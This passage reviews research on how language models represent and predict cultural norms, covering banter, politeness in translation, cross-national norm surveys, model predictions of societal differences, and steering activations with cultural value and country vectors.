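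In *The M-word*, Vergis and Terkourafi used questionnaires to study how Greek speakers understand the phrase. The friendly sense was dominant, and people agreed much less about the insulting one. They propose that the friendly meaning has become a convention between young men who are close, so the hearer doesn't have to work out that the speaker is joking. If so, the phrase could also be easier for a language model to interpret, since the model could learn the phrase and the type of relationship as a single pattern, though it would still need to infer the meaning of a newly invented insult.

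Even when the relationship is clear, banter can be partly serious. O'Driscoll (2024), in *The complexity of non-seriousness*, argues that seriousness varies independently on at least two dimensions, the feeling towards the hearer and the content of the remark. If someone greets a friend with "Late again, you useless lump", both the affection and the complaint may be real. A single scale from friendly to hostile would not capture the complaint.

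Reclaimed slurs raise the same problem with more at stake. Members of a group sometimes use a slur against their own group to express pride or solidarity, and moderation software often removes their posts. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems, including Gemma-2-9B-IT, the model in the slang experiment, on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected groups. None reliably agreed with the group members. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

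The people who labelled the posts often disagreed too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels and report chance-corrected agreement of only 0.06 to 0.21 for the three slurs. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, on which the AI systems also did worst. The annotators saw only the text of each post, which often didn't show who had written it or why. A poor score on such data doesn't prove that a model lacks the norm, because the label may depend on facts that are missing from the post.

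### Politeness and formality in translation

Trudgill warns that people outside Britain and Ireland may mistake banter for rudeness, even when the speaker is smiling. Translators have a similar problem, because a literal translation can change how polite or friendly a message seems. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American student who politely addresses a professor by first name. A Japanese reader of the translated message finds it slightly impolite.

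Havaldar and colleagues measured such changes by training a separate scoring model for each language on texts native speakers had rated for politeness, intimacy or formality. They scored each original with the model for its language and each translation with the model for the new language, then correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores keep the same relative pattern. Google Translate did best, with an average correlation of 0.58. GPT-4 did worse on politeness when translating into Japanese (0.39) than into English (0.61).

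The correlation does not show whether translation narrows the range of politeness. If three messages have politeness scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and their translations score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the rude message is no longer rude and the courteous one is much less polite. Havaldar and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of the scores. The standard deviation of politeness was 0.20 in text by Japanese speakers and 0.09 in translations from English. Spanish and Chinese translations were also more neutral than native text.

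Their remedy uses directions, but in a separate model that converts whole texts into vectors. For each pair of languages and each level of style, such as "slightly rude", they compute

v = (N₂ − N₁) − (T − N₁) = N₂ − T

N₁ and N₂ are the average vectors of native texts at that level in the source and target languages, and T is the average for translations of the source texts. N₁ cancels, so v is the difference between N₂ and T. Havaldar and colleagues add v to the vector of a new message, find the five native texts closest to the result, and give the translating model these texts as examples. The table gives the average correlations for GPT-4.

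| Style | Plain request to translate | Request to preserve style | With native examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Bilingual judges also preferred translations made with examples over those made with the request alone, in 61 per cent of comparisons for politeness and 63 per cent for formality.

The method needs a different vector for each language pair and style level, which is compatible with a single direction working in nine languages. Suppose that in two dimensions rude English averages (0, 0) and polite English (0, 3), while rude Japanese averages (5, 0) and polite Japanese (5, 3). Polite text then lies in a different place in each language, but the step from rude to polite is (0, 3) in both. Havaldar and colleagues measured distances between the averages and did not test whether the steps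 are parallel.

A translation can preserve a message's level of politeness and still be inappropriate. If a student's message scores 0.5 for politeness in both English and Japanese, the translation is as polite as the student intended, but a Japanese professor may expect 0.8 from a student.

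## How everyday norms vary between societies

How well a fixed direction could capture cultural differences depends on how often those differences stay the same across relationships. If Japanese readers always expected messages to score 0.3 higher on a politeness scale than American readers did, a translator or a steering vector could add 0.3 to every message. But if Japanese professors expected more politeness than American professors, while old school friends in Japan expected less than old school friends in America, no single correction would suit messages to both professors and friends.

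### Shifts and interactions

Researchers often measure an everyday norm by asking people how appropriate a behaviour is in some situation and averaging the answers. The invented ratings below compare society A with three others on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

| Scenario | Society A | Shifted | Stretched | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking on a bus | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
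| Kissing on a bus | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Arguing on a bus | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting 1 from each of A's ratings gives the shifted society, where people are stricter about everything. Doubling each rating's distance from 0.5 gives the stretched society, where the average is the same as in A but people make sharper distinctions. The reordered society also has the same average, but people there find arguing on the bus more acceptable than kissing. No rule like these two converts A's ratings into the reordered society's.

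In general, the rating of a behaviour in a situation by a society is

rating = m + B + S + C + BS + BC + SC + BSC

Here m is the overall average, and B, S and C are the effects of the behaviour, the situation and the society (C for culture). The other terms are interactions. BS, for example, makes laughing suitable at a party and unsuitable at a funeral, equally in every society. Societies can differ only through the four terms that contain C. C alone is a uniform shift across all behaviours and situations, and the three interactions that contain C cover all other differences between societies.

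The next table splits the ratings for kissing and arguing into these parts, pairing society A with each of the others. There is only one situation, so S and its interactions drop out.

| A paired with | m | B | C | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted society | −0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | 0 |
| Stretched society | −0.25 | ±0.75 | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| Reordered society | 0 | 0 | 0 | ±0.5 |

An interaction does not always change the order of the acts, as the stretched society shows. Two acts switch places only if the interaction outweighs the difference between them that all societies share.

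If one society is more permissive than another about all acts, a language model could capture the difference by representing each society's permissiveness along one vector and adding it to a general score for the act. It is harder to capture differences that depend on the act, because an earlier layer has to relate the society to the act, as it does when matching a form of address to an addressee.

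### Directness in five languages

*Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper, 1989) describes the project that produced the classic data on requests. Participants, mostly students, read a short dialogue with a gap and wrote what they would say. In one dialogue a student asks a flatmate to clean up the kitchen, and in another a police officer asks a driver to move a car. The researchers coded each request for directness, from "Clean up the kitchen" through "Could you clean up the kitchen?" to a hint that the kitchen is in a mess.

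One study compared requests in Argentinian Spanish, Hebrew, Canadian French, German and Australian English. In all five languages, people most often chose a middle level of directness, a conventional question such as "Could you…?" Speakers of Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew were the most direct overall and speakers of Australian English the least, which looks like a shift in the general level of directness. The languages broadly agreed on which situations call for more directness, but the gaps between them varied by situation, so there was also some interaction between language and situation.

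The project measured how people worded their answers, not how appropriate the wording was. A blunt request may be as appropriate to a Hebrew-speaking flatmate as a softer one is to an Australian flatmate. The answers were written rather than spoken, and none of the five languages has honorifics like those of Japanese, where discernment (following social convention in choosing polite forms) leaves speakers less choice.

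### Tightness as a single number

Tightness is the best-known single-number measure of a society's norms. Tight cultures have stronger norms than loose cultures and less tolerance for people who break them. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Respondents rated six statements, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." National scores ranged from 1.6 for Ukraine to 12.3 for Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1 and Japan at 8.6.

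Gelfand and colleagues argue that strong norms help people coordinate against threats such as war, disease and food shortages. Tight nations, where norms are strong, had faced more of these threats on average, but this correlation can't show whether the threats or the norms came first.

The same respondents rated 12 behaviours, including arguing, kissing and singing, in 15 situations. Gelfand and colleagues averaged these 180 ratings to measure how much the situations constrain people in each nation. Situations constrained people more in tighter nations. The correlation was 0.55, so tightness accounts for about 30 per cent (0.55²) of the variation in average constraint.

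Even a perfect correlation would have concerned only the shift, because a reordering can leave the average over behaviours unchanged, as it does between society A and the reordered society. A national score is also a weak guide to any one person's views. Differences between nations accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers about tightness and 31 per cent of the variation in their ratings of constraint.

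### One hundred and fifty scenarios in ninety societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which is large enough to look for interactions. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios that combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. Each person rated a random selection, so a society's average for one scenario comes from about 54 ratings. The participants were mostly young and many were students, but differences between the societies' samples on values such as religious belief broadly matched those in representative surveys.

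People around the world ranked the scenarios' acceptability in a similar order. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, so a direction that did not account for culture could still predict much of what people find acceptable. It would miss the smaller part of the variation that lies between societies.

To explain it, the researchers asked participants what someone who disapproved of each scenario would see as its main problem. The options included vulgarity, inconsiderateness and lack of sense. People in very different societies largely agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies makes no sense. When the researchers split the societies in half by moral values, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

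The moral value was what they call individualistic morality, the priority people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. They measured it with dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Ethiopia had the lowest score and Sweden the highest. The table shows how this score related to appropriateness ratings. A positive number means more individualistic societies were more permissive.

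| Effect of individualistic morality | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| On all scenarios | 0.13 |
| Extra effect on vulgar behaviours | 0.02 |
| Extra effect on inconsiderate behaviours | −0.05 |
| Extra effect where a behaviour is inconsiderate in that situation | −0.06 |
| Extra effect where a behaviour lacks sense in that situation | −0.03 |

The first row is a shift and the other four are interactions. Squaring each coefficient gives a rough idea of how much variation it explains. The squares are 0.0169 for the shift and 0.0074 in total for the interactions, so if the terms do not overlap, interactions make up about 30 per cent of the variation linked to individualistic morality. This estimate is crude because the coefficients are rounded. It also leaves out interactions unrelated to individualistic morality, so the interaction share of all differences between societies could be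 considerably higher.

A society's individualistic morality is a single number, but it could in principle change how acts rank in disapproval, because its effect depends on what is wrong with each act. Suppose a society with score M gives vulgarity a weight of 1 − M and inconsiderateness a weight of 1 + M. If kissing on a bus is purely vulgar and arguing is purely inconsiderate, to the same degree, people disapprove more of kissing when M is negative and more of arguing when M is positive.

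| Society | Kissing | Arguing |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| M = −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Because the effect of M depends on the act, a researcher might find a good direction for M in a language model and still be unable to tell from it whether people in a society object to kissing on a bus.

*Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general theory. Each act evokes a certain amount and type of moral concern, the type being its "moral flavour", and societies differ in their sensitivity to each type. The theory predicts 88 per cent of the variance in everyday norms across the 150 scenarios and 90 societies. That figure seems to include the differences between scenarios that all societies share. If those made up 80 per cent of the variance, a theory that ignored societies could already predict 80 per cent, and this theory would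 add 8 of the remaining 20 points, or 40 per cent of the cultural variance.

Change over time also depends mostly on the behaviour. The Global Study shared 12 behaviours and 10 situations with a survey by Gelfand and colleagues from about 20 years earlier, and the researchers compared average ratings in 22 societies. Acceptability rose by 0.56 points for crying and 0.48 for listening to music on headphones, but fell by 0.34 for flirting and 0.31 for arguing. The average change across the 12 behaviours was only about 0.06. The average squared change is 0.077 and the square of the average change is 0.003, so a uniform shift in permissiveness accounts for only about 4 per cent of the average squared change. The changes were too small to alter the broad order of the scenarios.

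### Predicting American norms

Language models predict the norms of at least one society very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios, each combining one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations. A sample of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios each on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each scenario, and its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the real averages.

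GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the group averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. Of three models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict an average while the participants gave their own opinions. If three people rate singing on a bus 4, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and two of them are off by 2, even if all three know what most people think. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgement of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard. That is plausible for the norms themselves, but some of the disagreement between people must still be about what ought to be allowed.

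The models' errors were also systematic, and different models tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. It also rated reading in church much lower than people did, perhaps because it did not account for prayer books.

### Predicting differences between societies

A model can predict American norms well and still predict poorly how other countries' norms differ from them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling compared four models with the Global Study in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). They named a society and a scenario, asked for the average rating people there would give, and averaged five answers for each of the roughly 13,500 combinations.

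A spread of 1 in the table would match the survey. The first two columns of numbers compare societies on the same scenario, and the last two compare scenarios within the same society.

| Model | Spread between societies | Correlation across societies | Spread across scenarios | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
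| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 0.87 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half and exaggerated the differences between scenarios. They predicted well which scenarios a given society accepts, but poorly which societies accept a given scenario. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

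Some behaviours were much easier for the models than others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.16 for arguing and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar, even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. They suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over kissing than over reading a newspaper. This explanation is provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models will probably have trouble with norms of speech, which Leibo and colleagues would count among the norms that people follow without being able to state.

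The models also made smaller errors for more developed countries, but most of that pattern disappeared after adjusting for how typical each country's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged. All four models reproduced a larger share of a society's departure from the world average for Asian societies than for any other group. Gemini reproduced 44 per cent for Asian societies and 29 per cent for Western ones. Western bias in these models is therefore not simply greater accuracy on Western norms.

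The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate norms today and 20 years ago. Only Gemini did better than a guess that every norm had loosened, predicting the direction of change correctly for 65 per cent of scenarios, against 56 per cent for the guess. Much of the other models' apparent success came from scenarios involving headphones. Without those scenarios, their estimates had no appreciable positive correlation with the measured changes.

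### Prompts in other languages and prompts that name no society

One possible explanation is that English prompts bring out an English speaker's view of the world. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies, using the language of each society's survey. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the societies' ratings spread out more, which removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall.

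A model's answers can vary more between countries without becoming more accurate. In a further test, the models answered about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When Claude answered about each country in that country's language instead of in English, the spread between countries nearly doubled, from 0.41 to 0.80. But the slope relating its differences between countries to the real ones, which would be 1 if it recovered them fully, stayed at about 0.4, so the additional differences mostly didn't match the real ones. The slope didn't clearly improve for the other three models either.

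The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is especially clean because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between the two countries' ratings, in English or Arabic.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. For three of the models, these answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For Claude, Australia came first and the United States second. The United States usually ranked in the less typical half of societies in the models' estimates, so typicality does not explain the match. The answers were also not especially close to Americans' own survey responses, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies, depending on the model. The models' default answers thus reflect their own estimates of American norms, which differ slightly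 from the survey results.

### Directions taken from a model's own answers

This default affects what a direction for a culture would mean. Suppose a researcher averages the activations on prompts that name Japan and subtracts the average on prompts that name no society. If the activations default to the United States as the answers do, the result is roughly the model's representation of Japan minus its representation of the United States. Subtracting the average for many named societies would give a clearer baseline, but both averages would still reflect the model's own estimates of those societies.

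Such a vector might be too short, because the model understates the differences between societies. It might also point the wrong way, because the model is often wrong about which societies are stricter. Increasing the steering strength can correct only the length, and it makes the effect of a wrong direction worse.

A short calculation shows by how much. Consider one scenario, and measure each society's difference from the average of all societies. Let the real differences have a spread of 1, let the model's have a spread of k, and let r be the correlation between the two. The mean squared error of the model's differences is then

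1 + k² − 2kr

If the model gave every society the same rating, k would be 0 and the error would be 1. If a steering vector scaled the model's differences to their true spread, k would be 1 and the error would be 2(1 − r), which is greater than 1 when r is below 0.5. The table uses each model's average values of k and r, so it only approximates a typical scenario.

| Model | Error of the model's own answers | Error after stretching to the true spread |
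|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 1.34 |

On a typical scenario, the models' cultural adjustments are barely better than no adjustment, and exaggerating them would be worse than ignoring culture. Part of the error is noise in the survey, but even after correcting for it, the correlations are below 0.5. Kissing is an exception, since GPT-5's correlation there is 0.62 and exaggerating the differences would give an error of 0.76. A stronger cultural vector could therefore improve the model's estimates about kissing, but the same vector at the same strength would make its estimates about talking worse.

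Researchers can avoid some of this by using people's ratings from the survey as labels. A probe trained on those ratings doesn't inherit the errors in the model's answers, but it can only use information that the activations contain.

### Why poor answers do not prove that the knowledge is missing

The survey comparison tests models' answers, and a model may represent information that it doesn't use when answering. Eriksson and colleagues list three possible causes of the small differences between societies in the models' answers: the models may contain little information about particular societies, the prompts may fail to elicit that information, or the models may convert it into numbers poorly.

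Bad use of the rating scale could explain the spread of a model's ratings across societies, but hardly the pattern of which societies it rates as stricter. If a model halved every difference between societies but was otherwise accurate, the correlation would still be 1. Rounding could lower the correlation, since a model that answers in coarse steps may give many societies the same rating. Claude gave all of them the same rating for one scenario. But the results changed little with a scale from 0 to 100, or with a direct question about how appropriate the behaviour is in the named society.

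There is somewhat stronger evidence that the English prompts did not elicit everything the models knew, because answers in local languages were a little more accurate. GPT-5 and Gemini reasoned on every question and had the two highest correlations, while GPT-5.4 and Claude did not use extended reasoning. But four models that differ in many other ways are too few to show that reasoning made the difference, and the companies have since released newer models.

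A mismatch between the people surveyed and the people the prompt asked about is a less likely explanation. Participants were mostly students, whereas the prompt asked about people in general. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students in 54 societies, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Looking inside a model could help distinguish knowledge it lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use. Unused knowledge would resemble the features that affected only Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe. A researcher could train a probe on activations to predict how each society departs from the average rating, then test it on societies and behaviours left out of the training. The test must leave out whole societies because, with only 90 of them and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe could memorize which ones are strict. If the probe predicted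 the survey better than the model's own answers did, the model would contain information that it doesn't use. A failure would be weaker evidence that the information is missing, as with Braun's probes for in-group reference. Researchers could also test for unused knowledge by intervening on a model's cultural representations.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia would be a good pair to hold out when training a probe. With the same Arabic wording for both, the probe could not succeed by recognizing the language and would have to use information in the activations about the two countries.

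## Steering toward cultures and cultural values

Researchers have added vectors to a model's activations to try to bring out what it represents about other societies. A value vector moves the model along a scale, such as from religious to secular. A country vector moves it towards one country, such as Turkey. A localizing vector makes it answer for the place the prompt suggests, so the same vector should produce answers typical of Turkey when the question is in Turkish and answers typical of Russia when it is in Russian.

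Value vectors, country vectors and localizing vectors are all fixed directions, but they differ in what the experimenter must know. A value vector requires knowing where each society falls on the value's scale, and a country vector requires knowing which country the user has in mind. A localizing vector requires neither, because the model infers the culture from the prompt.

### Moving a model along a value scale

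The Inglehart-Welzel map places societies on two axes, using answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust.

Models often refuse such survey questions or choose the middle of the scale. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, therefore turned the ten topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. Its score is

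P = exp(z₊) / [exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)]

Here z₊ is the model's raw score for the letter of the secular or self-expressive option, and z₋ is its raw score for the other letter. The researchers randomized which option was A, then converted the average scores into a position on the map.

They computed each vector from half of the dilemmas as a difference of means. They gave the model the situation with one option, then with the other, and averaged the differences in activation. None of these texts named a country. They added the vector at four layers of three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B).

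Stronger steering moved the models further across the map, but only up to a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6. A vector therefore cannot move a model to a society that lies beyond the point where the movement stops. This limit could arise because P cannot exceed 1, so steering has little left to change once a model almost always picks one option. It may also arise because models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. As α grows, (h + αv) / |h + αv| approaches v / |v|, so doubling a large α hardly changes what the next layer receives.

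The effect also depended on the setting. At a strength of 0.2, the vector for the survival axis moved Qwen 0.15 units towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 towards survival in legal ones, so the overall shift was close to zero. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, context can change the size of a vector's effect but not its sign. These shifts are small compared with the models' starting distance of about 2 to 4 units from the target countries. Llama moved towards survival in all three settings, although the vector is defined as pointing towards self-expression. Either the sign flipped somewhere in the procedure or the vector has the opposite effect in that model.

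It is also unclear how well the dilemmas measure values. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and found a significant relationship between the answers for six of the ten topics. For one of the six, trust, the correlation was −0.30, so people who expressed more trust in the survey tended to choose the trusting option less often. The dilemmas therefore clearly worked as intended for five topics.

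### When one axis moves the other

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, which Dang and colleagues call latent entanglement. They measure it by the ratio

E = |shift along the other axis| / |shift along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended value changed, and a ratio of 1 means that both changed equally.

| Model | Steering | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
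|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Vector alone | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama | Vector alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | Vector alone | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemma | Vector and country prompt | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Vector and country prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | Vector and country prompt | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A country prompt reduced the overall ratio in every model, most in Llama, but workplace dilemmas stayed highly entangled. The ratio, E, is hard to interpret when the intended shift is tiny. If a vector moves a model by 0.01 on the intended axis and 0.1 on the other, E is 10 even though both shifts are small.

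Entanglement might accurately reflect human values. The two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries because secular societies also tend to value self-expression, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this. If both axes are measured in standard deviations, a country that is 1 unit higher on one axis is on average about 0.47 units higher on the other. With the vector alone, the models moved by 0.72 to 0.81, so the human correlation would explain only part of the effect.

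The way the axes are measured may explain some of the rest. The map positions come from a factor analysis, in which a question can count towards both axes. The two axes also cover related topics. Abortion belongs to one and homosexuality to the other, so a vector that made a model more permissive about sexual matters would move it along both.

Reproducing the correlation accurately still causes problems for control, because some societies don't fit the pattern. In all three settings, steering Gemma towards Denmark with a vector and a Danish prompt moved it closer to Denmark on the traditional-secular axis but further away on the survival axis. A model steered only to be less religious also shouldn't become more trusting just because the two traits are correlated across countries.

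One could try to cancel the unwanted shift with the other vector. Suppose one vector moves the model by (1, 0.75) on the two axes and the other by (0.75, 1). If effects add, the first vector minus 0.75 times the second moves the model by (0.4375, 0), which is along the first axis only and less than half as far as the first vector alone moves it on that axis. But the more alike the two vectors' effects are, the less remains after the subtraction, and their paths across the map largely overlapped.

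### Vectors extracted with and without a country

Dang and colleagues also used average survey answers to write profiles of a typical person from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They extracted one vector without specifying a country and another with the profile in the prompt, then compared the effects of adding each while the model had the profile. The table gives the distance from each country's real position on the map, averaged over the four countries.

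| Model | No prompt or vector | Profile alone | Profile and country-free vector | Profile and vector extracted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, extracting the vector with the profile made no real difference. This supports the case for fixed directions, since the same value vector could serve several countries. But the results differed for some countries. For Vietnam, Gemma was 0.96 from the target with the profile-based vector and 1.67 with the country-free one. For Denmark, it did better with the profile alone (1.19) than with either vector.

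The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model and country, using other dilemmas, to bring the model as close as possible to that country's position. The best values ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. Much of the cultural information therefore came from the survey through the choice of strength. The researchers also used the same strength in all three settings, and in legal dilemmas it moved Qwen past Mexico's and Vietnam's positions on the survival axis by 16 and 10 per cent of the original gap, respectively.

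### Steering towards one country

A country vector can work only if the model represents countries in a usable way. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, using 4,334 statements about food, customs, etiquette and daily life in 22 countries. They removed the countries' names and trained linear probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations to identify the country. The best probe had a macro-F1 score of 53.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for guessing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each country, and a country's F1 score is high if the probe finds most of its statements and rarely assigns other countries' statements to it.

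A perfect score was impossible, because a statement such as "tea is popular" fits many countries. The probe's mistakes often involved neighbouring or culturally similar countries. About half of the statements came from GPT-4.1, so the score partly measures agreement between two models on what is typical of a country.

Khanuja and colleagues built a country's vector from the sparse autoencoder features most informative about that country. They subtracted each feature's average activity for all other countries from its average for the target country, then converted the differences back into a vector in activation space. One of these features responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The features most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations, so a vector towards Russia may also point towards foreign news coverage of it.

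They then asked Gemma for recipes, stories and other creative texts. Two language models compared steered texts with texts from prompts that began "I am from" and the country's name. Steered texts won 48 per cent of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24 per cent, and won 53 per cent on the rarity of the cultural details and lost 17 per cent. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether models lack knowledge of cultural differences or fail to use it. The results with steered texts suggest that some knowledge goes unused, at least for food and traditions.

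The comparison somewhat favours steering because, for each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering that scored higher than the prompt while keeping the text fluent. Rare details may also be invented, and no one from the 22 countries judged the texts. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than the prompt and helped only when the prompt also named the country. A vector can therefore contain details about a culture without identifying the culture clearly enough for the model to use them.

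Steering with a single vector also ignores disagreement within a country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests another method on dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash. The model answers each dilemma as a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country and as its average citizen, and the method adjusts the model's own answer using those four answers. The results were closer to people's real preferences than those from activation steering or from adding one fixed amount per country to the model's scores. Like the constant shift in politeness, a fixed amount cannot follow a target that changes from case to case.

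### One vector for local answers

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour in Japan, if the question mentions the country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit-implicit localization gap. They measured it with questions about names, cities and customs in Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States.

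They built country vectors for Gemma-2-9B by subtracting activations on plain questions from activations on the same questions after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". To get a localizing vector for Turkey, they averaged the vectors of the other four countries and added the result to questions in Turkish. Suppose each country's vector is a shared part u plus a part cᵢ of its own. The average of four is then

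u + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4

If the country-specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to one another, their average is half as long as each part, while u keeps its full length. The averaged vector therefore mainly represents what the countries have in common.

In the main test, each question had a local answer and an American one, so the vector might only have represented "not American". The results for the United States support this suspicion, because the best strength was −2, meaning that American answers became more common when the researchers subtracted the vector. They repeated the test with one option from each of the five countries, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

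| Country | Plain question | Localizing vector | Country's own vector | Country named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 37% | 60% | 85% |

This time the best strength for the United States was positive. The average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors made the model choose more American answers to questions in English, which a "not American" vector could not do. On average, the localizing vector closed about a quarter of the gap between a plain question and one that names the country, and the country's own vector closed about 43 per cent. Both figures may be slightly too high because the researchers report the best of several layers and strengths.

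A localizing vector is the closest thing so far to a fixed direction that adapts to context, but it relies on the language of the question, which only roughly indicates culture. The vector could not distinguish an Algerian user from a Saudi user if both wrote the same Arabic.

Country vectors transferred unevenly between tasks. Vectors built only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 per cent. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs such as how people celebrate festivals, the same vectors raised that share only from 75 to 77 per cent. Naming the country raised it to 86 per cent.

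In four of the five languages, GPT-4o rated the steered free-text answers as less stereotyped than answers to prompts that named the country. Some of the vectors seem to point to a region rather than a country. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the answer placed in the Levant, and the Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from southern India.

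### Changing a judgement or changing a letter

Researchers often measure steering by the probability that a model answers A or B, but this probability could change even if the model's values stay the same. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on NormBank, a collection of situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

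They extracted vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and then changed what the letters meant. If a vector from "taboo" to "expected" controls the judgement, it should make the model more likely to choose whichever letter now means "expected". If it still makes C more likely, it controls the choice of letter. The table gives the average change in log-odds for four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

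| Meaning of A, B, C | Towards the original letter | Towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
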